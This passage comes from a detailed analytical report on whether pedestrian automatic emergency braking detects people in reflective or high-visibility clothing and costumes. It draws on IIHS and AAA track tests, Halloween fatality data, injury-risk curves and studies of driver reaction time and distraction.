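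Clothes that are easier for a person to see were not consistently easier for the cars to detect, and one car's results were a poor guide to another's. In the dark, the reflective jacket raised the CX-5's speed reduction from 30% to 53%, while the CR-V did not slow for the jacket at any light level tested. The CR-V did best with white clothes at 10 lux but did worse with the same clothes at 20 lux.

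Each figure in the table rests on few runs. The testers did at most three runs for each combination of car, direction, light and clothing, and stopped after two if the car barely slowed in both or lost nearly all its speed in both. The 167 runs cover 78 combinations, or about two runs per combination and four per figure. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because they had only three cars and the results differed so much from car to car. The hit rates of 84% and 88% also depend on the mix of conditions tested, and a quarter of the low-beam conditions involved the strips. These rates are not estimates of how often the cars hit people on ordinary roads.

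The Forester probably slowed much less before its one collision, with the strips at 10 lux, than IIHS reports. IIHS says the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but 82% is the average for the condition. The total of 53 runs is consistent with two runs for every combination and a third for this one, so the average would cover five runs across both directions. If the car lost all its speed in four of them, it lost only about 10% in the fifth. The Forester's overall average speed reduction of 98% supports the same conclusion.

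### Work clothing by day and at night

Road workers wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric rather than on black. The fabric may fill in the outline between the strips, but Kidd and Spivey left open whether this would help. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested this combination in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its dummy wore either plain clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, an outfit that met Class 3 of the US standard for high-visibility clothing.

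The layout was almost the same as in the costume scene, with the same starting point, walking speed and car speed, on dry asphalt. The driver released the accelerator within half a second of a warning but did not brake or steer. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. Each car made five runs in each condition, and the table shows how many times it avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, plain | Day, high-visibility | Night, plain | Night, high-visibility |
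|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

All four cars gave a warning in all 40 daytime runs, so the unusual colour of high-visibility clothing did not prevent detection. This is mildly reassuring about the costumed pedestrian, who also crosses in daylight. But a mascot suit changes the position and proportions of the head, arms and legs, which a fluorescent shirt and trousers do not.

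The Tesla detected the dummy before its daytime collisions. When the dummy wore plain clothes, the car warned the driver when it was 24 to 27 m from the dummy but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because an electric car's motor drags on the wheels when the driver releases the accelerator. It hit the dummy at about 26 km/h in two runs and cleared it by 14 to 22 cm in the other three. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the car applied its emergency brakes in every run. A count of collisions therefore overstates how often a car fails to detect a pedestrian.

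In the daytime runs, the Accord began braking about 11.5 m from the dummy and stopped only 2.4 to 3.1 m short of it. At 40 km/h, a car covers that remaining distance in about a quarter of a second. The Accord could still stop if a costume delayed detection until shortly before the usual braking point, but it would hit the pedestrian if braking began more than about a quarter of a second after that point.

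At night, the Accord did worse than by day, even with the dummy in plain clothes. It responded in three of the five runs, warning at 7 to 11 m, compared with 17 to 18 m by day. It stopped in two of these and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h in the third. With the dummy in high-visibility clothing, it neither warned nor braked in any run, and hit the dummy at about 40 km/h each time. The Malibu did better with the high-visibility clothing, avoiding three collisions instead of one. These changes almost cancel in the totals, so 12 of 20 and 13 of 20 make it look as if the clothing had no effect.

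The night results are still a large improvement over 2019, when AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models and none of them warned or braked in any of 16 night runs.

### What five runs can prove

If a car has a chance p of avoiding the dummy in each run, it fails five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵. That probability stays above 5% until p reaches

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The Accord avoided workers in high-visibility clothing in 0 of 5 runs. By the usual 5% standard, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 45%, because a car with that rate would still fail all five runs about one time in twenty. The Camry's 5 of 5 is compatible with a rate as low as about 55% in any one condition, but its 20 successes in 20 runs make a rate that low across the four conditions very unlikely.

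The comparison between outfits is weaker still. If clothing made no difference to the Accord at night and its two successes fell by chance among the ten runs, the probability that both fell among the five runs in plain clothes would be 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. Counting a difference in either direction doubles this to 44%. For the warnings, which went from three to none, the figures are 8% and 17%. None of these meets the 5% standard. With five runs per outfit, only a drop from four or five successes to none, or from five to one, would meet it. If AAA had made fifteen runs per outfit and found the same proportions of successes, 6 of 15 against 0 of 15, the probability counting both directions would have been below 2%.

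The test order might also have affected the results. AAA finished the runs in plain clothes before starting those in high-visibility clothing, so the effect of anything else that changed during the session could be mistaken for an effect of the clothing. Five runs in one car are repeat measurements of that car. The Accord had covered 31,626 miles, far more than the other three, although a dealer had calibrated its sensors before the test.

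The IIHS results make chance a less likely explanation for the Accord's results. The CR-V, also a Honda, did not slow in any run with the reflective jacket or the strips. Those outfits were tested in twelve combinations of clothing, light and direction, or about 24 runs. Zero successes in 24 runs is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 12%. The two Hondas differ in model and year, and perhaps in software, but separate teams found the same failure in both. Together, the results are stronger evidence that reflective clothing at night defeats some Honda systems than the Accord's five runs alone.

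Seven models are too few to represent the cars on the road. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* describes tests of eleven vehicles at 40 km/h, with pedestrians crossing, standing still or walking away. Results at night with high beams were similar to those by day, but results with low beams varied widely. Hsu found no trend common to all the vehicles, and some behaved inconsistently from one condition to another.

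### Outline, glare or a filter

Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline. On black clothes at night, a camera may record the strips as separate bright lines, which the detector may not combine into a person. A detector trained on few such figures would be expected to fail this way. Hsu reviewed eight public pedestrian datasets from 2010 to 2020. Only three had night images, and none of those three recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. Carmakers disclose little about their own datasets.

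The camera could also be responsible. Reflective material can return so much light that the pixels showing it reach their maximum value. If the camera then shortens its exposure, the rest of the image darkens, including the wearer's face and legs, leaving little for even a well-trained detector to find. This would explain why the Accord failed with high-visibility clothing at night but had no trouble with it by day. It fits the CX-5's results poorly, because that car slowed by more than half for the jacket but not at all for the strips, which have much less reflective surface.

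Engineers may also have written software that discards bright reflections, because signs and marker posts shine in headlights and a car must not brake for them. CarAdvice's *AEB*, an article on the limits of pedestrian detection, reports that reflective signs have already caused false positives. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. A filter that prevents such errors could also discard a person wearing reflective strips. It is not public whether Honda or Mazda uses such a filter.

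Two of the three IIHS cars had radar as well as a camera, so at least one of the two that failed to respond to the dummy wearing strips did so despite having radar. Thin strips on clothing should make little difference to a radar echo. The car probably needed the camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking, but the radar may also have failed to detect the dummy.

A track test cannot separate these explanations because the tester controls the clothes and the light but can observe only the warning and the brakes, not the images, rectangles and scores inside the car. Hsu notes that driver-assistance networks in general are complex and proprietary, so outsiders cannot verify them by reviewing their structure and have to measure how well the car detects things. Hsu uses the warning as a sign of detection, and it is the best external sign. But a broken outline, an overexposed image or a filter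 would each explain equally well why the Accord gave no warning at night.

Testers could narrow down the cause by putting matt white strips on the black clothes in the same pattern and lighting them from above. The strips would break up the outline without reflecting the headlights back at the car. If the CX-5 still did not brake for the dummy, glare could not be the reason. Honda or Mazda could find the cause faster by examining the camera images and detection scores from one failed run.

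How far these results apply to costumes depends on what caused the night failures. If the cause was an obscured outline, a mascot suit could cause the same problem in daylight, because it also hides the shape of the body. If the cause was glare or a filter, the night failures have little relevance to a suit of matt fur or foam.

### What owner's manuals warn about

Carmakers themselves list clothing among the limits of their systems. CarAdvice reproduces a list from a Toyota owner's manual of pedestrians whom the car may not detect, and adds that most brands publish something similar. Several entries could describe a person in costume:

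- people shorter than 1 m or taller than 2 m
- people in oversized clothing, such as a raincoat, that obscures their silhouette
- people whose luggage or umbrella hides part of their body
- people in white who look extremely bright
- people whose clothes nearly match the colour or brightness of the surroundings
- people who are bending forward or squatting

An adult in an inflatable dinosaur suit could meet the first two conditions at once. Toyota's entry on oversized clothing concerns outline and its entry on bright white clothing concerns exposure, so the company evidently regards both as possible causes of a miss.

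The manual's list gives no failure rates, and a manufacturer has a legal incentive to include every doubtful case. The list also includes pedestrians in the dark, yet the 2025 Camry avoided the dummy in all ten of AAA's night runs, though that car may have newer software than the one the manual describes. By listing a case, the manufacturer admits that detection may fail, but the listing is weak evidence that it usually does.

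### What official tests require and what the dummies wear

No car sold in the United States has to pass a federal pedestrian-braking test yet. The federal standard will require cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Carmakers have until 2029 to comply, or 2031 if NHTSA adopts its proposed delay. The main industry group sued in January 2025 to block the rule, and the court put the case on hold a month later. According to Boursorama, the group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks for data on false positives and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the requirements themselves may change.

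The high share of US cars with AEB reflects a voluntary pledge by twenty carmakers that does not cover pedestrians. Under the terms described in IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a car qualifies if it slows by at least 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two vehicle-to-vehicle tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do far better and also detect pedestrians, which IIHS attributes partly to its own ratings. It introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night runs.

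In that rating test, the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. Under the system IIHS used before 2024, the Forester earned the top night rating, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". Even so, the CR-V did not slow at all for a dummy in black on an unlit crosswalk with low beams. A good rating is evidence of how a car responds to the standard dummy under the test's conditions, but the car can perform worse when the light or clothing changes.

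In Europe and other countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking on new cars and includes a pedestrian crossing test. Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, goes beyond this regulation. Its adult and child dummies follow ISO 19206-2, an international standard for pedestrian targets. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) cites the 2018 version of that standard. In 2026 the programme also began to score robustness, meaning how well a car copes when conditions differ from the standard test. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, say the aim is to reward systems that work under realistic variation as well as in idealised tests.

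For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists variations in speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare, but not in clothing. For example, the pedestrian may walk at 8 km/h, or the sun may dazzle the camera. Laboratories use these conditions to check the performance that a manufacturer claims for its car. A car could do well in all of them even if its detector had never been exposed to a mascot suit.

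Test organisations design standard dummies to look like a person to cameras and radar, but Kidd and Spivey see a risk that a manufacturer could adjust its software until it reliably finds that one figure. They recommend additional outfits that change the dummy's form as well as its visibility. AAA asks regulators to add high-visibility clothing and more night scenarios. A costume would change the dummy's form more than anything either group has tried.

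### The effect on real crashes

A 2022 analysis that Kidd and Spivey cite found that pedestrian AEB reduces the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no such benefit on dark roads without street lighting. IIHS was still using both findings in January 2025 and calls the effect on dark roads negligible.

The night estimate may be out of date for new cars, because the analysis could only include vehicles that had been on the road long enough to have crashes. In AAA's track tests at night, cars avoided 0 of 16 collisions in 2019 and 12 of 20 in 2025. But track performance does not translate directly into fewer crashes, because real pedestrians also run, stop, and step out from behind parked cars.

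Neither figure measures how well AEB works for people in unusual clothing, because costumed people are too rare to noticeably affect an average. If they were involved in one pedestrian crash in 10,000 and AEB never worked for them, the overall reduction would fall from 27% to 26.997%.

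## How place, speed and light set the risk

Costumed people hardly affect a national average, and that average is a poor guide to a street where half the pedestrians wear costumes for one evening. The harm to expect in a particular place is the product of four factors:

expected serious injuries per distance driven = N × m × d × h

| Factor | Meaning | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| N | Conflicts with a person of unfamiliar appearance, per distance driven | Who is on foot there and what they wear |
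| m | Chance that the system misses the person | Detector, clothing, light, speed |
| d | Chance that no human averts the collision | Mostly the driver's attention and the time left |
| h | Chance of serious injury in the collision | Impact speed, vehicle shape, age |

A conflict here means the car and the person will collide unless someone or something intervenes. The costumed pedestrian in the 40 km/h scene is in conflict with the car, but a mascot waving from the pavement is not, even if the detector gives it a score of zero.

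The risk therefore depends on more than the miss rate m. A 95% miss rate for mascots does no harm on roads where mascots never step off the kerb, but a 5% miss rate could contribute to several injuries in a carnival town. The system also misses some people in ordinary clothes, so only part of the product is due to the costume. The extra harm is N × (m in costume − m in ordinary clothes) × d × h.

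The factors also tend to rise together, so multiplying their averages can give too low a figure. Suppose half of all conflicts occur by day, with m at 0.1 and h at 0.1, and half at night on faster roads, with m at 0.9 and h at 0.5. The average of m × h is 0.23, but multiplying the average m of 0.5 by the average h of 0.3 gives 0.15. Anyone using the formula has to apply it separately to each kind of place and light, then add the results.

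### Exposure on Halloween evenings

N has the least data of any factor. Nobody has published a count of conflicts between cars and costumed people. The United States doesn't even have a high-quality national figure for how far people walk, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026).

Halloween deaths give an indirect measure of the risk. *Pedestrian Fatalities Associated With Halloween in the United States* (Staples, Yip and Redelmeier, 2018) compares pedestrian deaths between 5 p.m. and midnight on 42 Halloweens, from 1975 to 2016, with deaths in the same hours on the same day of the week one week earlier and one week later. The totals below come from a Reuters Health report by Carroll, and the counts for young children come from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Halloween can be deadly for pedestrians, traffic study finds*.

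| | Halloween | Comparison evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings | 42 | 84 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 608 | 851 |
| Deaths per hour | 2.07 | 1.45 |
| Deaths at ages 4 to 8 | 55 | 11 |

Pedestrian deaths were 43% more frequent on Halloween, or about four extra deaths each year. Among children aged 4 to 8 they were ten times as frequent, though that ratio rests on only 55 deaths on Halloween and 11 on twice as many comparison evenings. If the deaths were independent events, these counts would be compatible with a true ratio from about 5 to 19.

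The comparison does not show that costumes caused the deaths. The researchers suggested in a University of British Columbia press release that dark costumes, excitement and alcohol together made the streets more dangerous. But we cannot divide the rise in deaths among those causes without knowing how many people were out walking. David Hemenway, a Harvard injury researcher outside the study, told Carroll that the number of children on the streets explained the entire rise. If ten times as many young children were out as on an ordinary evening, the risk to each child was unchanged, but it doubled if only five times as many were out.

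The comparison evenings, 24 October and 7 November, are imperfect too. US clocks go back between them, so one always gets dark about an hour earlier or later than Halloween. The public health agency CDC noted in an older analysis that Halloween activities occasionally happen on another day, particularly when 31 October is a Sunday, and those evenings are not counted.

Almost no cars on the road in those years had pedestrian AEB, so the deaths are not evidence about m. They do support a high N on Halloween, concentrated between 5 and 8 p.m., when most of the danger occurred.

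Weaker evidence suggests that injuries are also more severe. *Pediatric Traffic Injuries on Halloween in the United Kingdom* (Hsu, Wiratama and colleagues, 2021) examined British children hurt in traffic from 1990 to 2017. Between 5 and 6 p.m. on Halloween, the odds that an injury was serious or fatal were 34% higher than on weekdays. But the researchers tested eight hours and found a statistically significant difference in only that one. With eight tests at the usual 5% level, chance would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. Their sorting of days also looks doubtful, because weekends account for about 1% of the casualties and the few public holidays for 21%.

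### Darkness

Light affects every factor in the product. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died on US roads, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). The Governors Highway Safety Association puts the share of pedestrian deaths that occur after dark at 76.5%, on lit and unlit roads combined. The share is 55% on local streets and over 80% on interstates and other freeways.

These are shares of deaths, and fewer people walk at night, so the danger to each walker at night must be greater than the shares suggest. If a quarter of all walking took place after dark (an assumed figure), then with 76.5% of the deaths, each kilometre walked in the dark would be about ten times as deadly as one walked at other times. Darkness alone would not explain the whole difference, because drinking and speeds also differ between day and night.

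AEB's performance depends on the light falling on the pedestrian. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, breaks down the IIHS crash analysis that found AEB made no difference on unlit roads. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 32% fewer pedestrian injury crashes in daylight and 33% fewer under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. AEB was therefore about as effective under street lighting as in daylight, at least for the mix of clothing people ordinarily wear. A trick-or-treater at 6 p.m. may walk under a street lamp and then along an unlit stretch of pavement, so m can change several times within one street.

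### Impact speed and injury

The last factor, h, has the best data. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they gave each case a weight that brought the sample into line with national figures. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for the sample, their formula for serious or fatal injury reduces to:

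h = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (v − 42.79)))

Here v is the speed at impact in km/h. Applied to the costume scene and to some other speeds, it gives these results:

| Impact speed | Example | Chance of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | Slow shuttle that does not brake | 3% |
| 19 km/h | Costume scene, slippery road, detection one second late | 7% |
| 26 km/h | Costume scene, dry road, detection at 8 m | 12% |
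| 30 km/h | Residential street, no braking | 16% |
| 40 km/h | Costume scene, no detection and no braking | 33% |
| 60 km/h | Main road, no braking | 75% |
| 100 km/h | Motorway, no braking | 99% |

Detecting the costumed person at 8 m, too late to avoid the collision, still cuts the chance of serious injury from 33% to 12%. The chance of death starts to rise at higher speeds than the chance of serious injury but climbs more steeply, reaching 10% at about 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

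Half of the crashes in the sample had impact speeds between 19 and 61 km/h, so the motorway figure is an extrapolation. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rose from 52% with a bonnet at the median car's height to 91% with one at the median pickup's height. The curve does not cover most trick-or-treaters, because Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 on the grounds that a bonnet strikes a child higher on the body. No one has measured whether a padded suit cushions the impact.

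Speed affects more than one factor in the product. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 40 cuts h from 33% to 7%. It also cuts the stopping distance on the slippery road used earlier from about 25 m to 7.5 m, which gives the detector and the driver longer to find the person. At 100 km/h, stopping would take about 50 m on the dry test surface and 142 m on the slippery road. Real crashes fit this pattern. In the IIHS analysis, cars with pedestrian AEB had 32% lower odds of a pedestrian crash where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less and 34% lower odds at 30 to 35 mph. At 50 mph (80 km/h) and above, there was no difference.

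### Four places compared

| Place | People who may look unfamiliar | N | m | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Road workers, emergency crews, stranded drivers | Very low | High in any clothing | Close to 1 |
| Residential street on Halloween evening | Children and adults in costume | High for a few hours a year | Unmeasured | Moderate |
| Festival or theme-park district | Performers and visitors in costume | High on many days | Unmeasured | Low to moderate |
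| Low-speed shuttle route | Anyone whom the route passes | Set by the route | Unmeasured, but with more time to detect | Low |

In 2024, 1,162 pedestrians died on US interstates and other freeways, or 16.6% of pedestrian deaths on known road types. The Governors Highway Safety Association lists stranded motorists, construction workers, first responders and tow truck drivers among them. Few wear mascot suits or similar costumes, but many wear the reflective clothing that kept some cars from braking in night track tests. When a vehicle hits a pedestrian crossing an expressway, the crash is fatal in 56.7% of cases, compared with 1.1% when the vehicle is turning.

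On the Halloween street, speeds are lower but pedestrians are harder to predict. They cross between parked cars, which gives a camera less time to see them. Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* adds that costumes can make children move differently, so a system that detects a child may still mispredict the child's path.

A festival or theme-park district may have the same density of costumes on a hundred days a year. Crowds tend to slow traffic, which lowers h, but they also hide people from the camera until the last moment. Crash records are a poor guide to such places because the federal figures exclude private property that the public does not regularly use for transport, including parts of some car parks.

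A shuttle at 10 to 20 km/h has the lowest h of the four. Its N depends entirely on the route. N is almost zero in an office park, but may be higher than on any ordinary street if the shuttle runs between a theme park's gate and its hotels. The shuttle also passes the same spot many times a day, so if its detector always misses a certain costume, every badly timed crossing by someone wearing it creates a new conflict. If nobody on board is driving, d rises too.

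### The product worked for two of them

All inputs in this table are illustrative except h, which comes from the adult injury curve. The unfamiliar person is a trick-or-treater in the street case and a worker in reflective clothing in the motorway case.

| | Residential street, Halloween evening | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| N, per million km | 20 | 0.0003 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| h | 0.16 (at 30 km/h) | 0.99 (at 100 km/h) |
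| Serious injuries per million km | 0.08 | 0.000085 |
| m for ordinary clothes | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Share of the injuries due to appearance | 80% | 2% |

Per kilometre, the Halloween street is more than 900 times as dangerous as the motorway, because conflicts are so much more common on the street. This is true even though the motorway has nearly twice the miss rate, six times the chance of injury in each collision, and a driver who is less likely to prevent the collision.

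Over a year, however, each place accounts for about 0.4 serious injuries per million cars, assuming the average car covers 5 km on such streets on Halloween evening and 5,000 km on motorways. Most of the street injuries depend on the costume, but on the motorway the system would have failed nearly as often if the worker had worn ordinary clothes. A detector that coped perfectly with reflective clothing would therefore prevent very few of the injuries there.

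The result is only as reliable as the value used for N. If trick-or-treaters came into conflict with cars twice per million kilometres instead of twenty times, the figure for the street would fall tenfold. No published data rule out the lower rate.

### Stated limits on AEB and the formal ODD

Engineers can change this product by restricting the conditions in which a driving automation feature works, called its operational design domain (ODD). Excluding residential streets lowers N, limiting the feature to daylight usually lowers m, and capping its speed at 30 km/h lowers h.

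AEB also has stated limits, but exceeding them doesn't trigger a handover or safe stop, because the driver is already driving. Above 73 km/h, the top of the range in the US standard, pedestrian braking may or may not work, depending on the manufacturer. Darkness is within the standard's limits, although owner's manuals warn that the system can miss pedestrians in the dark.

The informal limits are more complete in one respect, because Toyota's manual warns about oversized clothing, whereas an ODD seldom covers what people wear. If both evenings were dry, a residential street would have the same ODD entries for road type, weather and time of day on 30 and 31 October, although N might be many times higher on the 31st. An ODD could use a date or an event calendar as a proxy for clothing on Halloween, but this would not cover a mascot handing out leaflets on an ordinary day.

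### Why the car cannot check for costumes

A car has to detect when it has left its ODD, so adding "no unfamiliar costumes" to the ODD would not solve the problem. The car can measure its own speed, look up the type of road on a map, and estimate rain and light from its sensors. But to recognize an unfamiliar costume, it would first have to detect the person wearing it, which is the step that fails.

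Misclassifying a pedestrian can hide the problem just as well. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse, and that a car may have to yield to people in traffic but not to wild animals. If the detector gives a child in a dog costume a high score for "dog", the later software receives an ordinary, confident detection, with no sign that the scene is unusual.

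Neither of the detector monitors described earlier was reliable enough to fill this gap, and even a reliable one would have little time to act. Rain usually thickens over minutes, which gives a feature time to slow the car or hand control to the driver, but the costumed person in the 40 km/h scene reaches the centre of the car's path 2.9 seconds after stepping off the kerb.

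## Whether the driver can brake in time

If the detector misses the costumed person, the car neither warns nor brakes, and only the driver can prevent the collision. Whether the driver can brake in time depends mainly on where they are looking when the person steps off the kerb.

The 2.9-second crossing time is for a person who walks at full speed from the first step. If the person instead needs 1 m to reach 5 km/h, that metre takes 1.4 seconds and the other 3 m take 2.2 seconds. The person then reaches the middle of the car's path after 3.6 seconds, and a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 40 m in that time.

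Suppose the driver needs 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g, or 7.85 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The stopping distance is:

reaction + braking = 11.1 × 1.2 + 11.1² ÷ (2 × 7.85) ≈ 13.3 + 7.9 = 21.2 m

An attentive driver therefore stops almost 19 m short of the person without help from AEB. The car covers those 19 m in 1.7 seconds, so the driver can look away for at most that long after the first step and still stop in time. The injury figures below use Monfort and Mueller's curve for adults.

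| Driver looks away for | Outcome | Chance of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 18.8 m short | None |
| 1.0 s | Stops 7.7 m short | None |
| 1.5 s | Stops 2.1 m short | None |
| 1.8 s | Hits the person at 16 km/h | 5% |
| 2.0 s | Hits the person at 26 km/h | 12% |
| 2.2 s | Hits the person at 34 km/h | 22% |
| 2.4 s or more | Hits the person at 40 km/h | 33% |

The longest glance away that still lets the driver stop is only 0.7 seconds shorter than the shortest one that leads to an impact at full speed. A driver who looks away for 3 seconds looks up with 0.6 seconds left, half the reaction time, and hits the person before touching the brake. Braking late also doesn't give the person time to get clear. After a 2-second glance, braking delays the car's arrival by less than a tenth of a second, in which the person walks another 11 cm.

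The timeline assumes that the glance starts with the person's first step. If the glance started earlier, only the part after the step delays braking, so a 3-second glance that began 2 seconds before the step delays it by 1 second. The timeline also assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, nothing hides the person, the driver doesn't swerve, and the person neither stops nor runs.

### How quickly drivers react

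The reaction time is the least certain of these assumptions. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that drivers take about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds on average to start braking or steering after they perceive a hazard. The driver in the timeline is therefore slightly quicker than average. Road designers commonly assume 2.5 seconds, to allow for slower drivers and unexpected hazards.

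Changing only the reaction time gives:

longest safe glance = 3.6 − 0.7 − reaction time

The 0.7 seconds is the braking distance divided by the car's initial speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the longest safe glance falls from 1.7 to 1.4 seconds. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, it falls to 0.4 seconds, though a driver who never looks away still stops about 4 m short of the pedestrian.

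Drivers also react faster when the situation is more urgent. In *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*, Large, Harvey and colleagues had 24 people drive at about 40 km/h along a simulated high street, where pedestrians walked up to the kerb and some crossed. On average, drivers began braking 12.7 m from the pedestrian when a warning came 2 seconds before a possible collision, and 32.8 m away when it came 5 seconds before. At a steady 40 km/h, that means they began braking about 0.9 and 2.1 seconds after the warning.

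The 0.9 seconds is probably close to a best case, because five pedestrians approached the kerb in every five-minute drive and the participants soon knew what to expect. The same experiment suggests that an attentive driver loses little time without a warning. Drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator earlier with warnings, but the difference in when they began to brake was not statistically significant.

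*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that on a real street it is often unclear when to start timing a driver's reaction. One solution is to start when the driver first has surprising evidence of a need to act. For a costumed pedestrian, this may be later than the first step. A driver who sees a mascot at the kerb may think it is part of a promotion and expect it to stay there. If the driver recognises that the person is crossing only after they have walked the first metre, the car has already travelled 16 m. It still stops, but less than 3 m short of the person, even though the driver was looking ahead throughout.

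People in a driving simulation also braked more slowly when their expectations about a distraction were wrong (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025, *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*). Nobody appears to have measured how quickly drivers brake for a person in a mascot costume.

### How often and how long drivers look away

Observers in a 2024 US survey saw 4.5% of drivers handling a phone or similar device. Among drivers who looked 16 to 24 years old, the figure was 8.7%. Reagan's *Distracted driving* reports these figures and a federal estimate that 5.8% of drivers are using a phone, including hands-free, at any moment of the day. The observers watched drivers stopped at intersections, where people may pick up a phone more readily than on the move, so 4.5% could be too high for moving traffic. The survey did not count other distractions, such as eating, grooming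 and passengers.

Phone data give a better picture of the moments before a crash than police reports do. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) matched records from safe-driving apps to nearly 17,000 crashes. In the 30 seconds before impact, drivers were using a phone in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. The police had recorded phone use in less than 1%. The app figures include any unlocked screen, even one showing a map.

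When a crossing takes 3.6 seconds, the last few seconds before impact matter most. The apps registered someone tapping, swiping or otherwise handling a phone within 10 seconds of impact in 287 of 15,301 two-vehicle crashes, or 1.9%. The share among all drivers may be higher, because the people in this sample volunteered to be monitored. The apps cannot show where a driver was looking, and IIHS gives no separate figure for collisions with pedestrians.

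IIHS also says that looking away for 2 seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. In the timeline, 2 seconds is just beyond the longest safe glance. How long each glance lasts can matter more than how much time the driver spends looking away overall. Suppose a driver looks away for a share s of the time, in glances of L seconds each. The chance that the person steps out during a glance with more than 1.7 seconds left is:

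s × (L − 1.7) ÷ L

A driver who looks away 30% of the time has a 4.5% chance of such a failure if each glance away lasts 2 seconds, and a 20% chance if each lasts 5 seconds. The formula leaves out glances away that begin after the person has stepped out.

Drivers can also fail to notice a person while looking at the road. According to Reagan, drivers talking on a phone or otherwise mentally occupied tend to fix their gaze on the centre of the road and sometimes fail to process what they are looking at. Such a driver may never glance away and still need much longer than 1.2 seconds to react.

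Inattention and speed tend to occur together. IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* covers nearly 600,000 trips from 2024, in which drivers handled their phones more when they were speeding. All the trips included some interstate driving, so the pattern may be weaker on town streets. If the car in the timeline were travelling at 60 km/h when the person stepped out 3.6 seconds ahead, a 2-second glance would lead to an impact at 47 km/h instead of 26 km/h.

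### Attention when the car also steers

Some drivers also use partial automation (SAE level 2), which steers and controls speed while they supervise.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each lasting a month. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo equipped with Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which drove with the newest software, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier Volvo study, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the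 beginning.

In the second MIT study, 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, which at the time checked attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles, and roughly half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers took about 3 seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. That is almost twice the longest safe glance in the timeline, but a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up, and these drivers weren't asked to brake.

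Over the month, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond just in time to avoid an escalated warning. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. A quick response to a reminder is therefore poor evidence that a driver is watching for pedestrians.

Both samples were small, and one Tesla driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases in which the system locked someone out. The Volvo results come from highways, where people rarely cross on foot, and drivers may watch the road more closely on a busy town street.

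### Whether a miss leaves the pedestrian worse off

One defence of AEB is that when it fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is no worse off than if the car had no AEB. In either case the car continues at 40 km/h until the driver brakes, and a driver who looks up in time stops it.

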